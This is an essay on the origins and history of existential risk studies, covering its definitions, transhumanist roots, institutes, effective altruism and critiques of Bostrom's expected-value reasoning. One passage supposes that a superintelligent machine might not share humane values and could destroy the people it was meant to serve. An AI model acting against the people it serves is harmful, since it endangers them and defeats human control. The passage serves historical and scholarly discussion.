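# The narrow origins of existential risk studies and the efforts to broaden the field

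## What existential risk studies is and what its critics call narrow

Existential risk studies is the research field that deals with disasters that could end the human species and developments that could permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential, even if people survive. Its researchers study nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the collapse of societies. They also work on problems common to all of these, such as how to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Some prefer to call the field "existential risk research" or "existential risk mitigation".

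The field is young and fairly small. It took shape after 2002, and *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler et al., 2025) found about 150 new publications a year that use the field's main terms, some only in passing. Many of the most prolific authors work, or worked, at four organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Five of the review's nine authors belong to the Cambridge centre or the Alliance, so this is a count by insiders, but their data and code are public.

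Many critics who call existential risk studies narrow work in the field themselves, and they mean several different things by the word. To tell these meanings apart, readers need to know something about the field's two central definitions and the moral outlooks of the people who wrote them.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that, if the worst happened, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global. Its intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover from the harm or cope with it, and "terminal" if they cannot. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal, though not fatal, because it radically and irreversibly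 reduces the life the prisoner can lead. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

The companion term, "global catastrophic risk", is looser. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it for risks that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", which Jehn and colleagues call the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. Seth Baum's (2009) review of the book gave the editors' threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Later writers set the threshold far higher. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, put it at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or a comparable impact, which at today's population is some eighty times as many deaths as the 2008 threshold.

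A pandemic that killed 20% of humanity, more than one and a half billion people, would be a global catastrophe on any of the thresholds above, but it would be existential only if the survivors never managed to rebuild. Nothing on record is that bad. HuffPost published estimates that the influenza of 1918 killed up to one person in twenty and the Black Death nearer one in six. Bostrom acknowledged that an endurable disaster may still be horrible and unacceptable, but he also wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". That sounds callous, but it follows from a definition that measures a disaster by what it takes away from the entire future.

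A worldwide tyranny that killed few people but never ended would hardly be a catastrophe judged by deaths alone, although it would qualify under the wording about well-being. For Bostrom it would be existential, but only because it is permanent. He classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable, and a stable, repressive world government as a possible existential disaster.

Defining existential catastrophe by its permanence is awkward because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), an observer just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it would last. A definition that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015 avoids this problem by using the loss of expected value, which is the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If a new tyranny has a 90% chance of lasting forever,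 and lasting forever would destroy nearly everything worthwhile in the future, then humanity loses roughly nine-tenths of its expected value on the first day, and the event counts as existential even if the regime later falls.

Some in the field have used a simpler definition that covers only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Émile Torres's 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes the Cambridge centre's website, which then defined an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the whole species. That definition excludes the endless tyranny. Greaves thinks the simplicity doesn't justify this exclusion, since people who study worst cases worry about such outcomes at least as much as about extinction.

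The wider definition requires somebody to say what humanity's potential consists of. Bostrom conceded this for one class of his scenarios, writing that nobody can identify the disasters without knowing what is "desirable". His own view shows in the paper's list of existential disasters, which includes "technological arrest", where the transition to a society of radically enhanced beings proves too hard and never happens. Most readers would agree that endless tyranny is a disaster, but far fewer would say the same of a free and contented world that stays human.

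### Four outlooks that often travel together

That example comes from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Transhumanists hope for sharper minds, much longer healthy lives and richer emotions, and some look forward to successors so altered that they call them posthuman. A transhumanist may want these things only for himself and other people now living, without any concern for people not yet born. Bostrom noted in 2002 that many people want to stay alive long enough to have the chance.

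Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so additional happy lives count as a gain. On this view, a world of ten billion people with a well-being of 6 each (60 billion in all) is better than one of six billion with 8 each (48 billion), even though everyone in the smaller world is better off. Extinction would therefore mean losing every good life that would have followed. Henry Sidgwick reached that conclusion in the Victorian era, without considering posthumans. Other utilitarians deny that additional happy lives are a gain; Jan Narveson said that they favour making people happy and are neutral about making happy people. Even a total utilitarian need not consider extinction bad, since Greaves mentions writers who think that humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would raise the total.

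Longtermism holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and in its strong form the first priority. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as present ones and that there may be vastly more of them. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), the fullest short history of the field and the work of two participants in it, sets out the variants. The argument applies to anything a person values, including art and science, so a longtermist does not have to be a utilitarian. Some longtermists care mainly about preventing suffering on an enormous scale and have little interest in adding happy lives.

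Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. They compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one is. The movement began with global poverty, and a member who gives a tenth of her income to fight malaria may have no opinion about posthumans or the distant future. Still, the overlap with existential risk studies is large. In a history that runs to 2020, Beard and Torres gave their impression, without citing a survey, that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

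A person who holds all four views has an unusually strong reason to work on existential risk because, on those views, the future at stake contains immense numbers of people living far better lives than anyone does now. The field's founders tended towards these views, except for effective altruism, which did not yet exist.

### Five meanings of "narrow"

Critics who call the field's values narrow say that it started from this combination, or most of it. Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, describes work from the first decade of this century as often sharing commitments to utilitarianism, transhumanism and Bayesian reasoning (putting a probability on every belief and revising it as evidence comes in). Yet narrow values can go with a very wide choice of topics. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom applied a single standard, whether humanity reaches a good posthuman future, to nuclear war, engineered viruses,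 self-replicating nanorobots, asteroids, runaway warming, accidents in particle accelerators, hostile aliens and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that someone might switch off.

The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann criticises the field's choice of topics. She argues that it prefers "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, involve clever technology and belong to a recognisable discipline, and neglects slow, messy ones such as the loss of topsoil and fresh water. This kind of narrowness, too, can occur without the others. Pandemic research has a single topic by definition, but Jehn and colleagues, who guessed authors' gender from their first names, found nearly equal numbers of women and men in it. In the field as a whole, about three in four authors are men.

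Critics call methods narrow when researchers study one hazard at a time and trace a chain from the trigger to the catastrophe. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of causes. The 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic largely followed it, giving each of thirteen risks its own chapter. But its 25 authors had varied backgrounds and included a physicist, a federal judge and a specialist from the insurance market Lloyd's. One contributor wrote a chapter on treating risk as a property of systems, so the book emphasised individual hazards without excluding other approaches. Oxford researchers later moved somewhat away from studying hazards themselves. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) asked at which stage a defence could stop a catastrophe, whether by preventing it, containing its spread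 or making sure that some people survive.

Membership concerns which institutions, countries, professions and social groups the people doing the work come from. Most chapters of *The Era of Global Risk* (edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) come from people attached to the editors' own centre at Cambridge, though the book is broad by almost every other measure. It has chapters on volcanoes, models of social collapse, global injustice, disability and military AI, and its introduction cites utilitarian, idealist, agent-centred and social-contract arguments for reducing the risks.

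Beard and Torres credit effective altruists with an influx of resources that supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones. A field that relies on one movement's donors has a narrow funding base even if those donors support a fairly wide range of work, as these did. Beard and Torres report that the recipients included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI, and policy organisations concerned with nuclear weapons and public health.

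Each charge of narrowness needs its own evidence. A count of authors is evidence of who is in the field but little evidence of what they value, and a list of topics does not show who paid for the work. Critics often also claim that one kind of narrowness causes another, for example that donors with shared values steer research towards the risks they favour. Showing that both kinds exist is not enough to establish that one causes the other.

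### Who is arguing with whom

Defenders of the founding approach argue for concentrating on the very worst outcomes because, as Bostrom put it in a 2013 paper, even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount on many theories of value. Reformers inside the field want to keep the subject but open its values, methods and membership to many more people. They include Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who named the founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". Researchers of systemic risk, the risk that connected systems fail together, think lists of separate hazards miss much of the danger, because a modest shock can ruin an already fragile society. Critics from other disciplines, such as international relations, the humanities and the ethics of technology, question the field's framing, including who gets to say what humanity is and what its future should hold.

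People do not fit neatly into these positions. Kemp is a reformer who also co-wrote the review by Jehn and colleagues, which urges closer ties with research on systemic risk. He and Beard have both worked at the Cambridge centre, which effective altruists helped to set up.

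## Where the field came from

People worried about human extinction long before it became a research field. After 1945, many of the most prominent were scientists, including some who had helped create the danger they warned about. Researchers in existential risk studies later adopted much of their method, but the field's founders came mostly from a small circle of transhumanists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Critics who call the field's origins narrow usually mean this circle.

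### The scientists who gave warning

In 1945 scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* because they feared the consequences of their work. Two years later the *Bulletin* introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. The clock began at seven minutes to midnight. By 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded thermonuclear weapons, the *Bulletin* had moved it to two minutes.

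Fallout worried these scientists at least as much as the explosions did. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes genetic mutations, joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others in 1955 in signing a manifesto which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They thought a minority would die suddenly and the rest slowly. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began in 1957 and which won a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Beard and Torres point out that many scientists in this tradition, including Einstein, wanted some form of world government.

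Warnings about the environment appeared in the same period as those about nuclear war. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the marine biologist Rachel Carson wrote that contamination of the environment was, along with nuclear war, the central problem of the age, because pesticides such as DDT build up in the tissues of plants and animals. Ten years later the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*. Its researchers had built the first global models of how population, consumption, pollution and technology affect one another, and concluded that growth would reach its limits within a century if trends continued. Beard and Torres criticize two influential environmental books from 1948, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, as "dripping with racial prejudice" and with concern for the survival of the West in particular.

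The theory of nuclear winter grew partly out of research on the extinction of the dinosaurs. Until the 1980s, most scientists doubted that global catastrophes happened and attributed apparent mass extinctions to gaps in the fossil record. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. Three years later, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled a similar sequence for nuclear war, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks the sunlight and causes harvests to fail around the world. Sagan publicized the finding before the scientific paper came out, in a cover story for the magazine *Parade* that raised "a real possibility" of human extinction.

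Beard and Torres treat this sequence as a model case of the etiological approach. They also report that many concerned scientists opposed civil defence, famine relief and similar protections, partly because these might not work and partly because they might weaken the case for removing the danger itself. That position made sense for campaigners but was less useful to anyone who wanted to know how many people would survive a disaster.

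Two books came closer to the later field. One was *The End of the World* (1996), by the philosopher John Leslie, which examined a range of threats, including what he called "risks from philosophy", such as the doctrine that people ought not to have children. Leslie also gave the most detailed defence of the doomsday argument, in which people reason as if they had been picked at random from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity will total 200 billion, a random human has a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion. If it will total 100 trillion, the chance is one in a thousand. Being this early is therefore 500 times more probable with the smaller total, so someone who began by thinking the larger total ten times likelier should end up thinking the smaller one fifty times likelier. Beard and Torres say that people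 inside the field widely accept such arguments and that outsiders are generally sceptical. A common objection is that we were not in fact picked at random from all humans.

The cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He considered nuclear war, engineered diseases, nanotechnology, AI and physics experiments, and gave civilisation about an even chance of lasting the century. Beard and Torres think the number has little scientific value, though it attracted attention. The book came out a year after Bostrom's paper on existential risks, but it belongs to the older tradition of scientists warning the public. Rees later helped found the centre at Cambridge.

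### The transhumanists and their mailing lists

In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine named after a made-up opposite of entropy, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), partly a participant's recollection, calls the institute's email list perhaps the most important thing it ran. More's "extropianism" called for boundless expansion and self-transformation, and at first it had a clear libertarian streak. Bostrom remembers the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, as two of the more thoughtful regulars. A commenter on the Roots of Progress newsletter, apparently More himself, names Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as participants too.

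The transhumanist scene was small enough for one person to list its groups in an email. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) listed a Swedish group, a Dutch one, some extropians in Boston and the Extropy Institute, and asked whether he had missed any. He added that he would meet the British utilitarian David Pearce that Sunday to plan an association for Britain.

Three months later the plan had become a World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, announced to the list in February 1998. The mission statement in Bostrom (1998), *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, gave the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" and promised to make the public aware of the technologies' risks as well as benefits. Bostrom later said the founders also wanted to free the movement from the "cultishness"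 that some critics saw in its early gatherings.

Enthusiasts for technology set up the study of its disasters. Beard and Torres explain this by the fact that the technologies transhumanists most wanted were also among those most likely to kill everybody. Gene editing that slows ageing could also help someone build a pathogen, and a superintelligent machine could destroy the people it was meant to serve. Because of such dangers, the technologist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up certain lines of research altogether. Transhumanists could hardly accept that, because it would also mean giving up the future they hoped for, so they had to work out how to develop the dangerous technologies safely. This explanation is a reconstruction of motives, but the association's 1998 mission statement fits it well.

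Yudkowsky's career fits it even better. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that such a machine might not share humane values, and the institute turned to that problem instead. Today its staff call for a halt to AI development until someone has solved that problem.

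Beard and Torres date the Singularity Institute to 2005, but MIRI's own history puts the founding in 2000, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the exact date as 27 July 2000. The earlier date makes the institute older than Bostrom's paper. The institute, one of the field's best-known organisations, began as a transhumanist project to build the kind of AI it later treated as the greatest danger.

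### What the 2002 paper changed

Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the successor to the association's *Journal of Transhumanism*. Beard and Torres date the field from this paper because Bostrom treated all the threats together, whereas earlier writers had mostly examined particular scenarios, and because he measured a disaster by the potential humanity would lose.

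Neither idea was entirely new. Isaac Asimov had surveyed many ways for the world to end in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), and Leslie did the same in 1996. Sagan had counted people not yet born in 1983. He estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion more people could be born, roughly a hundred thousand times the number then alive.

Bostrom's addition was to apply one test, permanent loss of potential, to everything on the list, including futures in which nobody dies. He sorted the failures by how they turn out:

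- In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose.
- In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into posthumans.
- In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly loses nearly everything of value.

A reader with no interest in transhumanism can understand the category of bangs, but the other three categories depend on the idea of posthumanity. In a crunch, for example, the failure to become posthuman is itself the disaster. Transhumanism therefore shaped the structure of the paper. Many later researchers kept the paper's definition but dropped its four categories.

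The new field had a new account of what was at stake, but Bostrom and his colleagues largely studied how disasters happen the way the concerned scientists had, taking one cause at a time.

### The institutes

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, who thought of the present century as "make or break", funded it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, finds it surprising that the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer subjects with a track record and an obvious home in one discipline, and the institute's subject had neither. In its early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director.

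The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and existential risk was not yet its main focus. Sandberg, who had joined the staff by then, writes that researchers produced the required output while protecting some time for the questions they cared about more. By 2010 they had concluded that enhancement, a classic transhumanist topic, would matter much less in the coming years than global catastrophes and AI, and they set most of that work aside.

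A conference in 2008 and the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* helped turn scattered interests into an academic community. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference. The following year Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the institute much more money and attention. The institute's staff eventually reached about 40.

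Other centres followed. Seth Baum, whose background is in risk analysis, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, according to Beard and Torres. At Cambridge, Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. They announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding, and spent at least the next nine months "turning an important idea into a reality", according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post addressed to effective altruists. The centre was therefore not operating until after 2012.

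Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, helped set up the Cambridge centre and became its first executive director. Sandberg calls the Oxford and Cambridge centres "sibling institutes". The Future of Life Institute, which Beard and Torres date to 2014, became known for its conferences on AI in Puerto Rico (2015) and at Asilomar in California (2017). Oxford researchers took part in both.

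The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had barred it from raising money and hiring since 2020. Researchers left, and its largest team, which worked on AI governance, moved out of the university in 2021. Late in 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In a closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

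Sandberg is blunter and writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But Sandberg also faults the institute for neglecting university politics, misjudging several times how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and keeping the informal habits of a small group for too long. He writes that the university's insistence on conventional academic careers practically blocked the institute from hiring some people from under-represented groups. If he is right, Oxford is partly responsible for the institute's narrow membership. All of this is the institute's version of events, however, and Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete.

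### Effective altruism arrives

The field predates effective altruism. The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 and the Oxford institute in 2005, while the movement began to take shape in 2009 around Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, was a philosopher at Oxford and later became one of the best-known researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

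The two communities were already close. In 2006 the institute had helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about rationality and the future. Hanson had already been debating on the extropians' list in 1995. Yudkowsky's posts led to the forum LessWrong, and Beard and Torres count Overcoming Bias among the blogs closely associated with effective altruism.

Some effective altruists moved from global poverty to longtermism, a position that Nick Beckstead developed in his doctoral thesis. According to Beard and Torres, the vast majority of the earlier existential risk researchers embraced the movement, which also brought in many new people. Hilary Greaves switched from the philosophy of physics to moral philosophy to have more impact, and in 2018 set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

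The newcomers also changed how the field chose its problems. Many of them put the control of advanced AI first because they thought that few people were working on it and that more work could make a difference. Beard and Torres stress that these newcomers did not necessarily consider AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe. They took up engineered pandemics for similar reasons. Most of them leaned towards utilitarianism, but the movement itself was not committed to transhumanism.

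### Beard and Torres's three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves". They distinguish the waves by how researchers define the key terms, what values motivate their work, how they classify risks and what methods they use.

| | Transhumanist wave (from 2002) | Effective altruist wave (after 2009) | Systems wave (recent years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | Loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value | Looser and more varied; often just "human extinction" or "collapse" |
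| Values | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Longtermism and doing the most good, usually in utilitarian terms | Several; many researchers reject maximising future value |
| Classifications | Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers; also by cause | Causes ranked by neglectedness, tractability and importance | By weaknesses in society and its systems as well as by hazard |
| Methods | One causal chain at a time; arguments such as the doomsday argument | Expected-value calculations, expert surveys and simple models | Systems thinking and work across many disciplines |

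The scheme works best on definitions and values. It is weaker on classification, because effective altruists rank causes to help donors decide where to give their next pound, whereas Bostrom's four categories are kinds of catastrophe. Individual researchers also don't always fit into a single wave. Beard and Torres discuss Bostrom's later work on civilisation's vulnerabilities in their section on the systems wave, though they complain that he still thinks in terms of hazards. The same section covers Sandberg's work with two Oxford colleagues on layers of defence against extinction.

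Beard and Torres themselves write that the waves are not cohesive groups or schools, that many researchers have passed from one to another without noticing a change of mind, and that a later wave does not replace an earlier one. The last point fits poorly with the word "paradigm", which they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because Kuhn's paradigms usually do replace each other. They also waver on how deep the differences go. Early in the chapter they hope to show that apparently contradictory claims are complementary, but in the conclusion they call the two dominant paradigms "in many ways incompatible". The scheme is a very useful guide to when different ideas entered the field, but it should not be used to sort people into camps.

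Beard and Torres both took part in the history they tell, Beard at the Cambridge centre. Torres coined the term "agential risk" for the danger from people or machines that might cause an existential catastrophe if they had the means, and the chapter presents this as the first proposal of its kind. By the time the chapter came out in September 2024, Torres had become one of the field's sharpest critics, having published the essay "Against Longtermism" in *Aeon* three years earlier. Beard and Torres place themselves squarely in the systems wave, so readers have reason to be careful with their account of a field moving towards their own position. But they quote the founders at length and credit the effective altruists with real advances.

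### How old is the field, then?

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, starts the story centuries earlier. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a podcast interview with him, sets out his argument that for most of Western history, educated people believed nothing could destroy value for good. They expected to find minds like ours on other worlds, and on that view the loss of humanity would hardly leave the universe empty. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants.

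Moynihan does not count religious prophecies of the end as an exception. An apocalypse is part of a plan, and some conscious life usually goes on elsewhere, whereas extinction has no purpose and leaves nobody to judge it.

He argues that people could take extinction seriously only after fossils had convinced them that species die out and they had found a way to assign probabilities to unprecedented events. The idea spread from the eighteenth century onward. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a novel about the last man in 1805, and Mary Shelley published another in 1826. Lord Byron imagined people hurling mountains at an approaching comet. Sidgwick gave his utilitarian verdict on extinction in 1874.

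Beard and Torres accept nearly all of this. They cite Moynihan on why the idea arrived so late, and add that until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on nothing that could kill off humanity except the slow running-down of the universe. But they trace a group of researchers who share a name for their subject, rather than the idea that Moynihan traces.

Beard and Rachel Bronson's account, in which the field starts in the nuclear age, is a more serious rival because the atomic scientists had organisations as well as ideas. The Bulletin was publishing regularly and Pugwash was holding regular meetings decades before Bostrom wrote. In 1983 John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, which set out to bring philosophy to bear on "nuclear and other threats to global existence". Apart from the emphasis on nuclear weapons, this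 aim was much like those of the later institutes.

Starting the history in 2002 is also somewhat circular, because defining the field by the term "existential risk" makes it begin with Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its standard definition that year. If the field were defined as everyone who has worked to prevent human extinction, its origins would include Carson, Sagan and Pugwash and would not be narrow.

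The careers of the people involved are evidence of the field's origins that does not depend on what the researchers called their subject. A co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg, who contributed to the association's founding documents, worked at the institute and wrote its final report. Hanson became a research associate there, and Yudkowsky, who had started the Singularity Institute, spoke at the 2008 conference. An Oxford administrator then became the first director of the centre at Cambridge. None of the older bodies supplied the new institutes with nearly as many staff.

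The claim of narrow origins holds for the organised field called existential risk studies, but not for worry about extinction, which is much older and came from many sources. It holds best for the years up to about 2010. After that, the field also drew on the older tradition, because Rees came to the Cambridge centre as a concerned scientist and Price came from the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy.

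## The case for the founders' approach

The founders' reasons should be judged separately from their biographies, because a small circle of people with unusual hopes can still be right about a danger. Their central argument is that the future could contain a vast number of good lives, which count for as much as present ones. Since extinction would prevent all those future lives, they conclude that even slightly reducing its likelihood is worth a great deal. Nick Bostrom developed this argument in papers published in 2002, 2003 and 2013, and Toby Ord presented it to general readers in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

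### How large the future could be

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) begins with an estimate of future lives that leaves out space travel. Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years. If a billion people live on it throughout that time, there will be 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, about a hundred thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

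The number grows if people settle other planets. Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, and calculates a total of 10³⁴ years of life. This implies that about 10¹⁹ stars are within reach.

For the largest of his main estimates, Bostrom replaces biological people with computer simulations of human brains. He assumes that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once. With 10¹⁹ stars shining for five billion years, that makes roughly 10⁵⁴ years of life, which he calls a lower bound.

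The last column of the table multiplies the number of lives by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸.

| Who lives in the future | Years of life | Lives of 100 years | Expected lives gained by cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| People on many planets | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| Digital minds | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

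Much of the bottom row is guesswork. The figure for a star's computing power comes from the futurist Robert Bradbury and assumes nanotechnology that nobody has built, and the whole row has no value if simulated brains don't feel anything. But the argument doesn't depend on that row, because even in the top row, a reduction in risk far too small to measure is worth 100 million lives.

### Why those lives should count

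Bostrom says that he is using a simplified version of one class of moral theories. He assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who cares only about people now alive would reject the last assumption. As Bostrom acknowledged in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), such a person might consider extinction comparable in seriousness to world poverty and disease.

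The assumptions leave open what makes a life good. Bostrom allows for relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. He also writes that some discounting of future goods would not change the result, but this is true only if the discount is tiny or shrinks over time. At a constant 1% a year, an endless stream of equal yearly benefits is worth only about 100 times one year's benefit today, so the distant future adds almost nothing to the total.

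Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show what extinction takes away. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is larger than the difference between the two wars, but Parfit thought the opposite. With today's population, the first war would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants might have a billion years ahead of them. Parfit's judgement assumes that the survivors would recover.

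In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that a total utilitarian with a transhumanist's hopes should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, loses the chance of about 10²⁹ digital lives, or 10¹³ biological ones, so a utilitarian might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technology. Bostrom replies that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts at least a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it all by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

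### A sum that comes out wrong

The argument's most famous sentence, which Beard and Torres quote from the 2013 paper as an example of expected-value reasoning, contains a mistake. In it, Bostrom supposes that there is only a 1% chance that his estimate for digital minds is right, and concludes that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

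Anyone can check this in three steps:

1. 10⁵⁴ years of life make 10⁵² lives of a hundred years. A 1% chance of those lives is worth 10⁵⁰ lives.
2. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
3. 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰ lives.

A hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰, so the sentence understates the result by a factor of ten billion. The printed paper has the same wording, so Beard and Torres copied it correctly. A reader who raised the problem in the Effective Altruism Forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation* also calculated 10³⁰, and a commenter agreed.

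The most likely explanation is a simple mistake. No obvious rereading of the inputs gives 10²⁰. Leaving out the 1% gives 10³², and so does counting years instead of lives. There seems to be another mistake on the previous page, where Bostrom equates 10⁵⁴ years of digital life with 10⁷¹ computer operations. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, 10⁷¹ operations would take 10⁵⁴ seconds, not years.

Correcting the sentence strengthens Bostrom's conclusion, so the error doesn't help his critics. Beard and Torres complain that effective altruists tend to repeat such claims uncritically, but they reprint this one themselves without noticing that the calculation is off by a factor of ten billion. An error of that size doesn't change how people react to numbers this large.

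### The rule of the "okay outcome"

Nobody can run calculations like these before every decision, so Bostrom offers a shortcut called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it for choices made out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he calls it a rule of thumb at best, since people have other moral aims too.

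Maxipok differs from the better-known rule of picking the action with the best worst case. Some existential risks are beyond anyone's control, so the worst case for every action is that humanity is about to end. Bostrom points out that the worst-case rule therefore implies everyone should start partying now. Maxipok instead directs attention to the risks that people can reduce.

Maxipok treats every okay outcome as equally good, which makes it simple but crude. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of a future that is barely okay, and another gives an 89% chance of one that is a hundred times better. Maxipok favors the first, even though the second has far higher expected value. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) paired their expected-value definition of existential risk with "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good, which, if taken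 seriously, requires doing more than avoiding disaster.

### Does surviving this century win the whole future?

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote one of the most damaging objections to the arithmetic while at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist thought. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that more good lives make a better world, but disputes how many lives a reduction in risk would add.

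Bostrom multiplies a small change in probability by all the lives of the next billion years. This is correct only if the change applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries of that period. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need to bring the risk below about two in a million per century and keep it there. Leading estimates for the present century are around 15 to 20%. A reduction that sounds tiny could therefore require making the world about a hundred thousand times safer, and keeping it that safe through centuries that nobody alive can influence.

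If the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, humanity would survive about five more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the average to six. With a population of a billion, that would add about a billion lives, which is an immense good but only a ten-millionth of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate.

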